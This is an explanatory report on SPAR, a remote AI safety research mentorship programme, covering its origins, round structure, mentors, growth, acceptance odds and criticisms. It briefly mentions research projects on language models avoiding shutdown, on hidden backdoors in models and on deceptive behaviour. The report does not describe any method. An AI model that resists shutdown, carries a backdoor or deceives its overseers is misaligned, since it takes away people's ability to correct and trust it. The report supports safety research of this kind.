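# SPAR: a part-time, remote research mentorship programme in AI safety

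## What is SPAR, and how did it begin?

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a part-time, remote programme in which people who want to work on the risks of advanced AI do a research project under an experienced researcher. Each round lasts three months. Mentors propose projects and choose their mentees, who work between 5 and 20 hours a week. At the end, the teams present their work at an online event called Demo Day. The core subject is AI safety, the study of how to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm, which includes alignment, the work of making such systems pursue what people intend. The organisers also take projects on policy, security, biosecurity and the social effects of AI, according to SPAR's spring 2026 home page, *Research program for AI risks*. SPAR began as a project of student clubs, and the nonprofit Kairos has run it since the spring 2025 round.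 Kairos (2026) describes it as the largest research training programme in the field.

### The gap after the introductory course

By early 2023, university clubs concerned with AI risk commonly brought in new members through a reading course modelled on AI Safety Fundamentals, but they had no equally common next step for technically strong students who had finished the course and wanted to apply it. The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (2023), a club at the University of California, Berkeley, known as BASIS, gave this gap as the main reason for SPAR in its account of the first round. Its organisers thought research was a good next step because many of the strongest students preferred it to anything else a club could offer. They also thought a project might produce a useful result and would give some indication of a student's prospects as a researcher.

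One reader doubted this last point in a comment on the account's copy on the forum LessWrong, SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* (2023). The reader warned that such judgements are noisy, because a poor result is weak evidence of low potential and a good one can come from luck or strong collaborators. The reader quoted the organisers as promising "a very strong signal". The text now has only "signal", so the organisers seem to have accepted the criticism.

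Several clubs had already tried small research programmes, and they generally reported having too few organisers and struggling to find researchers willing to supervise. BASIS proposed to pool the work across universities, so that one set of organisers would handle all the applications and mentors could choose from more applicants. It also believed that many researchers had project ideas ready but nobody to carry them out.

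To find enough mentors, BASIS was willing to recruit people who were less established in the field. SERI MATS (now MATS), a better-known training programme for alignment researchers, mostly relied on well-established people to lead its groups. BASIS thought that graduate students, and some of the people then being trained at SERI MATS, could supervise undergraduates well if they had a good idea and the patience. A programme that accepts graduate students as mentors can grow faster than one that waits for senior researchers to volunteer, because it has far more people to draw on, though they have less experience.

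### The Stanford and Oxford models

The BASIS organisers in Berkeley credited the programme's name and much of their material to Stanford AI Alignment, a student group that already had a "Supervised Program in Alignment Research". Gabe Mukobi, who founded and led the Stanford group, and Aaron Scher had shared the material with them. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where people pitch projects to donors, Mukobi listed the supervised research programme among the group's activities, along with three alignment classes, hackathons, discussion groups and a community of more than 100 active core members. The programme's name now uses "for" instead of Stanford's "in", though the organisers of autumn 2023 wrote "on".

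SPAR's second model came from Oxford, where students founded the OxAI Safety Hub in January 2022 and soon ran supervised research projects called Labs. In *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group*, they estimated that a Labs project took about an hour of the expert supervisor's time each week, and they thought the format especially valuable if a shortage of mentors was holding the field back. The estimate deserves some caution, since the founders later added a notice that they no longer endorsed everything in the post. The format lasted, and AI Safety Hub (2023) described a 12-week summer programme in which participants worked in groups of three to five, unpaid for lack of funds. Three groups had papers accepted at workshops. The programme then became LASR Labs, which is full-time, lasts 13 weeks and takes place in London, while SPAR stayed part-time.

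Unlike the Oxford organisers, who took an active part in assigning project tasks, the Berkeley organisers left the projects to the mentors. This departure from the Oxford model soon caused trouble.

### The spring 2023 round

BASIS began preparing about a month before the semester and wrote to AI safety researchers around Berkeley and San Francisco. One organiser expected three to five projects, but twelve researchers sent proposals. Two of them shared a project, so the published list has eleven. Three researchers came from Berkeley and its Center for Human-Compatible AI, three from the research nonprofit FAR AI, and one each from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and the AI company Anthropic. The other four were each affiliated with both SERI MATS and a European university or institute.

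The projects varied widely. Leon Lang proposed to study how agents trained by reward might learn to evade shutdown. Marius Hobbhahn's team was to play an "auditing game", searching small models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Erik Jenner wanted a literature review. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic offered ordinary open-source software work so that students could learn research engineering skills.

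Berkeley students had roughly a week to apply, up to 25 January. BASIS made a second form for the wider AI safety community, which turned out to supply most of the applicants:

| Applicants | Applied | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | 34 | 17 | 50% |
| Elsewhere | 62 | 21 | 34% |
| All | 96 | 38 | 40% |

Mentors saw the Berkeley applications first, and the organisers acknowledged that this gave their own students an advantage. The numbers are also small enough that the gap between the two rates could be chance (a simple test of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.12). For both reasons, the rates are not a sound comparison of quality. BASIS promised a single process for everybody in later rounds.

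Mentors chose their own teams, many of them after interviews, and most projects called for strong experience with deep learning or reinforcement learning. Mentors understandably preferred students who had done research before, and the people who got in tended to have good research experience in machine learning already. This conflicted somewhat with BASIS's aim of giving students a first chance to test themselves at research.

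The club accepted people who were new to AI safety. Its reading group had only started in autumn 2022, so it could not expect every good applicant to know the field. Anyone without the equivalent of AI Safety Fundamentals had to take the club's student-led course (called a "DeCal" at Berkeley) alongside their project. The organisers believed that combining the two made their members much stronger technically. Berkeley participants could also earn research credit through the club's faculty adviser, the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The semester included a weekend retreat with the Stanford group, where researchers gave talks and answered questions, and ended with project presentations.

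BASIS had listed three public write-ups by that summer, and it called the list incomplete. The student workshop at ACL 2023, a computational linguistics conference, accepted a paper on misinformation and GPT-4 by Kellin Pelrine's team. Jenner and colleagues compared methods for checking explanations of what a neural network computes. Lang, with Simon Lermen and Teun van der Weij, tested whether language models avoid shutdown in written scenarios, though the project's original title was about reinforcement learning agents. This is a respectable result for a first attempt in a single semester, but it covers three of eleven projects, and BASIS did not say how many stalled.

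The organisers were frank about what went wrong:

- Most of the work fell on one person, partly because messages between applicants and mentors were urgent and partly because that person had not delegated.
- They started late, which left little time to advertise. Some computer science students who heard of the programme liked it but had already committed their time elsewhere.
- They had not planned the application process step by step.
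- They had no funding. Similar student programmes had failed to get any and time was short, so BASIS did not apply, and it could not promptly repay participants for computing costs.
- They had little ability to see which projects were going off track.

A bigger team and an earlier start would fix most of these faults. The last is harder to fix because BASIS kept its own workload low by spending little time on the projects mid-semester, and so learned little about them. The organisers wanted to stay better informed next time and to help correct a project's course.

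### From three campuses to Kairos

BASIS ran the next round, in autumn 2023, with the clubs at Georgia Tech and Stanford. Gaurav Sett announced it as an intercollegiate programme for undergraduates and junior graduate students anywhere in the world. The organisers took applications in two waves because Berkeley and Georgia Tech teach in semesters and Stanford in quarters, according to SPAR's home page at the time. The waves were not strict, and mentors reviewed applications as they arrived. The first wave had 18 projects, most of them in alignment. For the second, Sett asked for more work on engineering and on governance, meaning the laws and institutions that might control AI.

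In SPAR's *For Mentors*, the organisers wrote that the programme's main value was collecting proposals and applications in one place, for students whose own institutions had no such projects. They still kept supervision light, asking mentors for a minimum of one hour a week, the same figure the Oxford students had arrived at, and letting mentors leave their teams to manage themselves.

In 2024 the organisers added some checks. SPAR's *Information on being a mentor* lists a midterm report due on 12 April, a little over five weeks before the earliest spring projects finished, and a final report due on 31 May, with separate feedback reports at both points. These reports directly, if modestly, addressed a problem from spring 2023, when the organisers knew too little about how projects were going. A midterm report can show that a project is in trouble while there is still time to act, but a team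 can lose several weeks before the report is due. The organisers were no stricter about which projects they accepted. By default they hosted every proposal, and they wrote privately to mentors whose projects did not fit the guidelines.

For the summer 2024 round, which ran from 14 June to 10 September, SPAR (2024) announced that the programme was expanding beyond university students and that a small team outside university groups now ran it. The announcement named the Stanford, Berkeley and Georgia Tech groups as the original organisers. Those groups organised the autumn 2023 round, but BASIS had run an earlier round by itself.

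Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $189,350 to SPAR for matching aspiring researchers with mentors. The recipient was SPAR itself, so the grant most likely dates from between the unfunded spring of 2023 and the move to Kairos in October 2024. It is unclear how much SPAR received, because Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists a $13,300 grant to SPAR for the same purpose, in almost the same words. These may be two separate grants, but it seems likelier that a single grant was later reduced, in which case SPAR received about 7 per cent of the larger sum.

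On 25 October 2024, Covarrubias and Topaz (2024) announced in *Introducing Kairos* a new organisation that would support people early in their AI safety careers and run SPAR. They wrote that the programme was in its "fifth iteration". SPAR had run two rounds in 2023 and two in 2024, in spring and summer, so the fifth was either an autumn 2024 round or the one they were then preparing for February 2025. Kairos also took over a mentorship scheme for organisers of university AI safety groups, which had recently split off from the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project*, Open Philanthropy gave Kairos $886,285 in October 2024 to support AI safety groups, with no mention of SPAR.

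SPAR appealed to its new owner, Kairos, which had a very small staff for most of its history and looked for programmes that cost little for each additional participant. BASIS had built SPAR that way in 2023, partly because it had neither money nor people. Kairos also inherited a drawback that the Berkeley students had first regretted that year, which was that they could not tell which projects were in difficulty. In 2026 Kairos was hiring research managers to follow projects and support the less experienced mentors.

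### In what sense is it linked to universities?

SPAR's calendar still reflects its origin. The spring 2025 round ran from 10 February to 17 May and the spring 2026 round from 16 February to 16 May, both close to an American spring semester. In January 2026 SPAR told applicants that there would probably be no other round until the autumn.

Recruitment links SPAR more loosely to university groups. Kairos supports nearly 100 of these groups through its Pathfinder Fellowship, and SPAR is an obvious next step for members who have finished an introductory course. BASIS described a gap at this point in 2023, and Kairos now works on both sides of it by supporting the groups and running SPAR. The groups do not control admission, because mentees apply individually and mentors choose among them.

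No university runs SPAR, and participants don't need to be enrolled at one. For the first round under Kairos, SPAR's *Build AI Safety Skills Through Mentorship* (2025) invited undergraduates, graduate students and professionals, and by 2026 the programme explicitly invited mid-career people too. Its tie to any one campus was weak from the beginning. A Berkeley club ran the programme in spring 2023 and showed mentors the Berkeley applications first, but 21 of the 38 participants came from elsewhere.

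## How does a SPAR round work, and who are the mentors?

A round begins with the mentors' proposals, and applicants then choose among the named projects. SPAR set these dates for spring 2026:

| Stage | Dates |
|---|---|
| Mentors apply with a project proposal | 5 November to 5 December 2025 |
| SPAR gives mentors its decisions | 15 December |
| Mentees apply to projects | 17 December to 14 January 2026 |
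| Applicants learn the result | 2 to 6 February |
| Teams do the research | 16 February to 16 May |
| Teams continue if they wish | After 16 May |

Recruitment took 103 days, two weeks longer than the research. SPAR seems to have extended the deadline for mentors, since its call for mentors had set it at 30 November.

### From proposal to Demo Day

A proposal has to describe work that a team can finish in three months, with each mentee working 5 to 20 hours a week. SPAR also asked mentors for a "theory of change", meaning an explanation of how the work would help reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Biosecurity projects, which SPAR first accepted in spring 2026, could be about something other than AI as long as they might help against biological attacks that AI makes easier. SPAR generally turned down laboratory work because the programme is remote.

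SPAR told prospective mentees in 2025 that its staff vet both mentors and projects before publishing a list of them. The application form has general questions and questions the mentor sets for the project. Mentors can read applications and hold interviews while the form is still open, so a popular project may fill up before the deadline. In autumn 2025 some projects started before the round did, and SPAR warned that their mentors would focus on applications submitted within the next two weeks.

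Mentors alone choose their mentees, and they can take as many as they are able to supervise. They aren't committed to a project until they accept someone, so they can also take nobody and cancel it. Some projects on the published list may therefore never run.

Once the work starts, mentors spend 2 to 10 hours a week on supervision, compared with a minimum of one hour in 2023 and 2024. In its spring 2025 guidance, SPAR expected mentors to meet the whole team every week and each mentee individually every week or two. It put the total work on a project at 5 to 100 hours a week, which ranges from one person's spare-time work to the equivalent of two or three full-time staff. Mentees could join more than one project, but an organiser would check on anyone who took on more than 30 hours a week.

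Projects can apply for grants of up to $30,000 for research expenses, such as computing time and paid access to commercial AI models. The spring 2023 round was unfunded. The grants matter most for technical projects, where a team may need to train a model or run thousands of queries.

Teams have also had to write midterm and final reports since 2024. In spring 2025 SPAR said it wanted both mentors and mentees to have something to show for their time, but it left the closing poster session optional. By spring 2026 it was telling mentors that regular written reports would keep mentees making steady progress.

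At Demo Day, teams present posters and short talks. In one year, SPAR awarded $7,000 in prizes at the event. The audience includes people from MATS, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, so mentees can show their work to people who might later hire them. SPAR promotes the event to applicants as a career opportunity.

SPAR reports that many mentors and mentees keep working together after a round officially ends, often to finish a paper. Some projects also lead to others. For example, Georg Lange's earlier SPAR team built AI agents that explain single features inside a language model. In the spring 2026 project list, Lange proposed a follow-up in which agents would explain whole circuits, the groups of features that together produce a piece of the model's behaviour.

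### Who can be a mentor

SPAR was easy to join as a mentor in its early years. In its autumn 2023 call, it sought senior graduate students, faculty or professionals, but under the accompanying guide, anyone "legibly qualified" to lead the project they suggested could also be a mentor. According to the 2024 guide, there was no "application process" for mentors.

By spring 2025 SPAR was vetting mentors and giving more senior ones a wider choice of projects. Senior graduate students, postdocs, faculty and technical staff at AI companies could propose any AI safety project. Junior graduate students and MATS scholars (trainees in the MATS programme) had to propose projects close to their existing research. Anyone else needed very clear credentials, and SPAR would consider undergraduates only in exceptional cases.

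The spring 2026 rules kept these tiers and added a general standard. SPAR now typically accepts people with at least as much research experience as a late PhD student or a MATS scholar. The bar probably did not rise sharply, since SPAR wrote in a note to its spring 2026 call for mentees that it had not changed the bar since autumn 2025. The larger change came earlier, when SPAR stopped hosting proposals by default and began to vet them. The standard is also fairly flexible, because a late PhD student has usually done several years of research while a MATS scholar may have done much less, and junior graduate students can still apply.

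SPAR wanted junior mentors from the start because they far outnumbered established researchers. The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students also hoped to attract senior mentors by letting them set their own entry requirements.

Under Kairos, SPAR has had another reason to take junior mentors, which is to train them. In 2025 it told them that they could test whether leading research suited them, and it called mentoring an "extremely important and neglected skill" in AI safety. For the autumn 2025 round, it required no mentoring experience and promised guidance to newcomers. This makes sense for a growing field, which will need team leaders as well as team members, but some mentees will have a supervisor who has never supervised anyone. The 2026 standard does little about this because it measures research experience, and a good researcher may still be a poor manager.

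Mentors of any rank get help with a project that they might not have time to do alone. SPAR advertises the project and does the administrative work, and the mentor gains experience of managing research. According to SPAR, many mentors invite mentees back for further projects or hire them, and a mentor should learn far more about somebody from three months of working together than from an interview.

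### Where mentors work and what they study

The spring 2026 mentors came from several kinds of employer:

- AI companies, such as Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire.
- AI safety nonprofits, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- The UK government's AI Security Institute.
- Think tanks such as RAND and the American Enterprise Institute.
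- Biosecurity organisations such as SecureBio.
- Universities, among them Cambridge, Harvard, Oxford and MIT.

Some mentors take part in a personal capacity, so an employer's name on the list does not mean that the employer supports the project. Gabriel Kulp's two entries, for example, state that RAND does not endorse them. Mentors also vary widely in seniority. Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor, is listed alongside PhD students and MATS scholars, and about one project in ten has a mentor who gives "independent" as an affiliation.

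When SPAR opened applications for the round, it counted the projects by field:

| Field | Projects |
|---|---|
| Alignment, evaluations and control | about 58 |
| Policy and governance | about 45 |
| Security | about 21 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 18 |
| Biosecurity | 11 |
| Philosophy of AI | 7 |
| AI welfare | 6 |

Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and control is the study of how to prevent harm from a model that people cannot trust. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network computes its answers. Those who work on AI welfare ask whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally.

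These categories overlap, so the counts add up to 166 even though the project list had only 137 entries. For instance, Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio proposed comparing the screening of DNA orders with older controls on explosives and drug precursors, a project that falls under both biosecurity and national policy. The number of projects is also a poor guide to the number of mentors, because Charles Martinet offered six projects and many other projects had two or more mentors.

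The projects draw on fields as different as computer security, history and mathematics. Kulp wanted to find out whether an attacker could learn what a model is writing from the radio signals or power use of the chips it runs on. Alex Mark of the fellowship programme ERA proposed to study how Japan's samurai lost their position after 1868, for lessons about how people might gradually lose power to AI. Joar Skalse planned to define mathematically how "agentic" a goal is.

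SPAR influences this mix by deciding which fields to accept, but mentors decide which projects to offer within them. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), calls a fellowship project "more like a bet than a menu". On that view, the counts are better evidence of what these researchers thought worth three months of other people's time than of what the field most needs.

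### An applicant's chances

SPAR does not require research experience, and many mentees have none. But mentors often want something very specific, such as economics, technical writing or practice in fine-tuning models, and a strong applicant without it may lose to a weaker one who has it. In SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the organisers urged people to pick projects that match their skills and to apply to many of them. They supported the second piece of advice with acceptance rates from autumn 2025, which appear here with a rough calculation of the chance per application:

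| Applications sent | Accepted by at least one project | Implied chance per application |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% | 8.9% |
| 3–5 | 20% | 5.4% |
| 6–10 | 33% | 4.9% |

The calculation assumes that each application in a group has the same chance of success, *p*, independent of the others. Someone who sends *n* applications then has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of getting at least one place. If everyone who sent 6–10 applications had sent eight, then (1 − *p*)⁸ would be 0.67, because 67% of them got nothing, and *p* would be about 4.9%. The same method, with 1.5 and 4 applications, gives the other two figures.

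Applicants who sent more applications were more likely to get in somewhere, but the implied chance for each application fell from about 9% to about 5%. If it had stayed at 8.9%, eight applications would have produced a place about 52% of the time, compared with the actual 33%. However, the midpoints are only guesses at how many applications people in each group sent. If everyone in the lowest group had sent two and everyone in the highest had sent six, the implied chances would be almost the same, at 6.7% and 6.5%.

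If the fall is real, it is probably because people apply first to the projects that suit them best and have less time for each application when they write ten. The results are also unlikely to be independent. SPAR is right that each application gets a separate evaluation, but the mentors all see the same person's record, so an applicant whom one mentor finds too inexperienced will probably strike others the same way.

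The figures do not prove that sending more applications raises an applicant's chances, because the people who sent 6–10 may have been keener, better prepared or qualified for more projects. To separate these effects, SPAR would have to compare people with similar backgrounds who sent different numbers of applications. Its advice is still sensible, since another careful application to a suitable project is unlikely to hurt. But an applicant who goes from two applications to eight should not expect their chances to rise from 13% to 33%.

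Which projects someone applies to may matter as much as how many. In autumn 2025, the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. Even if the most popular project's mentor had taken five people, only 2% of its applicants would have got in. SPAR now marks projects that have few applications, but warns that the mark attracts applicants and places can go quickly. Mentors can also reject every applicant, even when there are few.

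SPAR advises people who want to improve their chances to prepare in ways that produce evidence of skill. Technical applicants can take the ARENA curriculum, a course in the engineering side of AI safety, or try to replicate a published paper. Those interested in policy can write about AI for a class or a blog. SPAR also tells rejected applicants that the gap between them and the people who got in can be small, and that the next round will have different mentors. The change of mentors matters because each one uses their own selection criteria.

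### Supervision

The mentor also runs the project from week to week, and SPAR's own staff have had little part in it. In late 2025, Kairos advertised for someone to work part-time on the programme, organising workshops, helping with Demo Day and meeting participants individually (*Contractor, Supervised Program for Alignment Research*). With so few staff, the organisers relied heavily on written reports to learn that a team was in trouble, a weakness that had worried the Berkeley students in 2023.

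Kairos set out to change this in 2026. In its advertisement for a *Head of SPAR*, it acknowledged that the programme had "outgrown the bandwidth currently available to it". The new head would hire research managers and probably manage at least two people within a year.

A second advertisement, Kairos' *SPAR Research Manager*, described these managers' duties. They would check in with mentors regularly, help them narrow a project to a workable size and deal with problems involving mentees. They would also talk briefly with mentees one to one and follow up when midterm feedback pointed to a problem.

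The managers could not replace the mentors. Kairos put a round at more than 130 mentors and 400 mentees, so two managers would each have about 65 mentors and 200 mentees to look after. A 20-minute conversation with every mentee would take a manager about 67 hours, which is feasible once over three months but impossible every week. A manager's salary of $130,000 to $190,000 a year is also high by SPAR's standards, equal to four to six of the largest project grants.

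Later in 2026 Kairos reported that it had hired a new lead for SPAR. It still planned to hire the research managers, who would support newer or less experienced mentors. That is probably the best use of so few people, since first-time mentors are the least likely to notice early that a project is failing.

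## How far has SPAR grown, and what do its participants go on to do?

SPAR's first round, in spring 2023, had 38 mentees. Kairos expected well over 500 for autumn 2026. The table gives the organisers' figures for each round, with a dash for any missing figure. The acceptance rates are calculated from those figures.

| Round | Projects | Applicants | Mentees | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 11 | 96 | 38 | 40% |
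| Autumn 2023 | 18 in the first wave | – | – | – |
| Spring and summer 2024 | – | – | – | – |
| Spring 2025 | 46 | – | over 150 | – |
| Autumn 2025 | 80 | – | 309 | – |
| Spring 2026 | 137 | 2,400 | over 400 | about 17% |
| Autumn 2026 | – | 6,000 | well over 500 (expected) | about 8–9% |

Counts of SPAR's projects are approximate. SPAR advertised 46 projects for spring 2025, but SPAR (2025) listed only 43 for that round's Demo Day, so a few either never ran or did not present. For autumn 2025, Kairos counted 80 projects, with mentees in 55 countries, while SPAR promised more than 90 at Demo Day. SPAR said its spring 2026 project list was about 50% longer than the previous one, which fits better with the higher number.

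SPAR has grown since 2025 by adding projects rather than enlarging teams. The average project had about four mentees in autumn 2025 and about three in spring 2026, if every listed project ran. The spring 2025 Demo Day list names about 165 different people. About half the teams had three mentees or fewer, but one on collective intelligence had 24 and one on the economic risks of advanced AI had 17. Mentees on teams that large probably get much less of a mentor's time.

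Kairos says SPAR has "quintupled in size" since Kairos adopted it. That is correct only if Kairos is counting from a round of 100 people or slightly more, presumably in 2024. The programme has grown a little more than threefold since spring 2025.

### The odds of getting in

The acceptance rates for 2026 assume that 2,400 and 6,000 are numbers of people. They may instead be numbers of project applications, since Kairos wrote "applications" and one person can apply to several projects. The assumption seems likely, though, because Kairos elsewhere reported more than 2,000 "applicants" for a round, and 2,400 applications across 137 projects would average only about 18 each, which seems low when the most popular project of the previous round had 249.

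On that reading, about one applicant in six got a place in spring 2026, and about one in twelve in autumn 2026 if Kairos took the number it expected. It may have taken more, since SPAR (2025) forecast "over 200" mentees for autumn 2025 and the programme took 309. If the autumn 2026 intake exceeded its forecast by a similar proportion, there would be about 750 mentees and an acceptance rate of 12.5%. SPAR would have needed 1,000 places to match the spring rate.

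Guides for applicants have kept repeating an acceptance rate of 20%, which dates from autumn 2025 and covered only people who applied to three to five projects. The *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* included that condition when it gave the figure in May 2026. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, a directory updated in November, cited the roadmap for a rate "closer to 20%" at part-time remote programmes in general, without the condition. By then the figure was two rounds old and roughly double SPAR's likely rate. An applicant, yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, put the overall rate for autumn 2025 at about 18%, which would mean that some 1,700 people applied.

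Applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000, but Kairos reports that many of the additional ones are weaker and that the number of good ones has grown more slowly than the total. Strong applicants therefore face more competition than before, but less than the rise in applications suggests, and their chances have probably not halved.

### Why it grew

An extra mentee costs SPAR very little. The programme is remote, and in 2025 SPAR described it as a volunteer programme. Kairos had three staff in January 2026, shortly before a round with more than 400 mentees, and they were also supporting university groups. Stipends for mentors and mentees were still only an idea in 2026, when Kairos listed them, along with a third round each year, among the changes a new head of SPAR might make. Paying 500 mentees $5,000 each, for example, would cost $2.5 million a round.

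Mentors do the supervising, so SPAR can only grow if more of them volunteer. It found many of them by covering more subjects. The autumn 2025 round had more than 30 policy projects, and the next round had about 45 and added biosecurity.

Interest in AI risk has risen even faster than the number of places. According to Kairos, applications to other organisations have also risen sharply. Many applicants mention recent events, such as the appearance of Claude Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, or an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers.

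In 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $50 million to Kairos for two years, which Kairos called one of the funder's largest commitments to AI safety "fieldbuilding", the work of bringing people into the field and supporting them. SPAR had already passed 400 mentees and received its 6,000 applications when Kairos announced the grant, so the grant does not explain that growth. Kairos had grown to 12 staff by then and wanted 18 by the end of the year. For SPAR, it planned to hire more people and put less effort into keeping down costs such as computing. The grant also covers workshops, student groups, an incubator for new organisations and a shared database of people looking for work in the field. Kairos did not say how much of the money SPAR would get.

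Coefficient Giving's case for such grants rests partly on two surveys it ran in 2020 and 2023, which *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes. The funder asked a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, more than 60% named a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important factors. This is decent evidence that programmes of this kind can matter, but not much evidence about SPAR itself, which had barely started by the second survey. Because the surveys covered only people in the field or close to it, they also cannot show how many others went through a programme and then did something else.

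### Jobs

Kairos estimates that about 80 people have taken full-time jobs at what it considers core AI safety organisations after going through its programmes. To produce this published estimate of its own results, it started from the records of all past participants and had an AI agent search for those now working full-time in AI safety. Staff then checked each person by hand and kept only those whose employer met a fairly high standard of commitment to AI safety or policy.

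The count of 80 people in jobs is probably low, because the manual check removes people the agent wrongly included but does not add those the agent missed, such as people with little about them online. In spring 2026 Kairos said it had trained more than 1,000 people, so the count covers at most about 8% of them. Many of the others were still at university or had only just finished a project, so the share could rise considerably as they graduate.

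The estimate covers every Kairos programme, including the one for organisers of university groups, and has no separate number for SPAR. It also doesn't show how many of the 80 would have found such jobs anyway. Kairos believes that a large fraction of these careers are mainly due to its work because its programmes reach people early, many of the 80 had taken part in no other organisation's AI safety programme, and surveys before and after each programme support this view.

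These reasons are suggestive but weak. Someone whose only programme was SPAR might have joined another if SPAR had turned them down, since there are now more than 20 research fellowships in the field. Surveys before and after the programme can show that people changed over three months, but not that they would have stayed the same without it. Greta, a mentee in spring 2025, wrote on SPAR's site that she was offered an AI safety job at Google during the round and that the experience had "no doubt helped". It may well have, but the offer came before the three months were up, and Greta was probably a strong candidate from the start.

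Kairos could better test SPAR's effect on careers by following both accepted and rejected applicants and comparing how many were working in AI safety a year or two later. This would be especially useful for popular projects where a mentor had several good candidates and few places, since the gap between those accepted and rejected can be small. Lists of alumni can't show this effect because they leave out the people who were turned away. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, which presents data on more than 600 former fellows, describes the counterfactual effect as especially valuable to know, but its author admits to having no way to measure it.

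Eighty careers in about two years is 40 a year. At that rate, the grant's $25 million a year would come to roughly $625,000 per person placed. Kairos plans to do much more than before, so the real figure should be lower, but it needs either many more placements or some very valuable ones to justify the spending.

### Five to nine months

When Kairos started, it worried that people early in their careers would take too long to become useful if powerful AI arrived soon. It estimated then that its best participants needed one to three years to have an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. It thinks the change is mainly due to a greater sense of urgency. More people are dropping out of university to work on AI safety, or leaving well-paid jobs to retrain.

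The new estimate applies to a small group, which for SPAR might be the top tenth of participants, or about 40 people in a round of 400. Kairos concentrates on them because it assumes that a few very good people account for most of the benefit. That may be true, but the typical mentee can learn almost nothing from the estimate about how soon to expect a job.

The estimate could also be too optimistic even for the top group. Kairos bases it on how quickly promising people have recently been moving into the field. Among people who joined a programme in early 2026, only those who found a job within months would have one by late summer, and the slower ones would not show up yet. Unless Kairos corrected for this, recent participants would look faster than earlier ones even if nothing had changed. The estimate may also be partly circular, if staff are more likely to judge someone promising because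 that person moved quickly.

### Papers and returning mentors

SPAR says that most projects lead to published papers or preprints co-authored by mentees. If so, it has improved a lot since spring 2023, when the Berkeley organisers could list write-ups from three of eleven projects by the summer. Preprints are papers posted without waiting for peer review, so the claim is better evidence that teams finish their work than that the work is good.

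SPAR reports that its projects have had papers accepted at ICML and NeurIPS, two of the main machine learning conferences, and have been covered in *TIME*. On its page for the Demo Day of 11 May 2025, SPAR credits that spring's projects with acceptances at both conferences. NeurIPS normally announces decisions in September, so SPAR either added this later or is referring to work that began before the round. SPAR does not say how many papers each conference accepted, or whether they were in the main programme or at workshops, which are usually easier to get into.

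The lists of participants also show that some people return to SPAR. Simon Lermen, who worked on Leon Lang's shutdown project in spring 2023, was a mentor two years later, with two mentees studying the dangers of AI agents. Kellin Pelrine, a mentor in the first round, returned in spring 2025 with seven mentees and a project called "Information Safety". Gabriel Kulp had five mentees that spring studying how the chips that run AI models might leak a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or carry hidden messages. Kulp proposed related work in 2026.

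Mentors are busy and can leave at any time, so those who return presumably think their teams were worth the effort. This is modest evidence that mentees do useful work, and it does not depend on survey answers. But three examples are too few to show how often mentors return.

### Objections to growing faster

When Kairos announced the $50 million, a commenter who admitted to knowing little about its internal workings warned that it was spreading itself "quite thin" by starting many new things at once. The commenter also guessed that Kairos overestimated how clear success would be in each. Kairos' plans partly meet these concerns. Each main programme is to have its own team, which should protect SPAR from competing demands on the same few people, and Kairos says it will drop the new projects if its assumptions fail. But to do that, Kairos has to be able to tell when a project is failing, and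 separate teams don't make this easier. The problem applies to SPAR as much as to the new projects, because the best measure of SPAR's success so far is a count that mixes several programmes together.

Another objection was that Kairos might help AI companies move faster. Better safety work could let them build more powerful systems sooner, and some of the people Kairos trains might go on to help build those systems. Someone who runs a university AI safety group, and does not work for Kairos, replied that Kairos screens applicants for their motives, helps them think about whether to work at AI companies at all, and also supports people in policy. This person argued that because so few people work on safety, training one safety researcher would probably be worth it even if it meant also training one "capabilities" researcher, meaning someone who makes AI more powerful. They thought the actual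 ratio was much better than that.

The objector was not satisfied, and asked what would happen if AI progress at its current speed needed nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. In a made-up example, a field with 90 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers gains 10 of each. The safety share rises from 10% to about 17%, which is good if risk depends on the balance between the two. But if companies can't advance without enough safety work, 20 safety researchers are enough to support 180 capabilities researchers. High salaries will attract the rest, and progress could then go twice as fast.

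The two sides disagree mainly about whether a shortage of safety work is what slows companies down, and neither offered evidence on this. Kairos's published estimate counts only former participants at organisations it considers aligned with its mission. Its search for alumni presumably also found people who now do capabilities work, and it could at least say how many.

The third objection comes largely from Kairos itself. In April 2026, Kairos published *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* with a plan for a new training programme. It argued that the field was now shorter of generalists, who manage programmes and run or start organisations, than of researchers. It estimated that research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, against about 300 in programmes for other kinds of work. SPAR's two rounds that year offer at least 900 places in total, so it is responsible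 for a large part of the imbalance. Organisations told Kairos that a research vacancy often drew dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies might draw hundreds of applications but five or fewer people who met the basic requirements.

This evidence is informal, drawn from Kairos's own experience and conversations with about 30 senior people, and Kairos had a new programme to promote. But *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* had made a similar point in August 2025, arguing that almost all entry programmes were for researchers.

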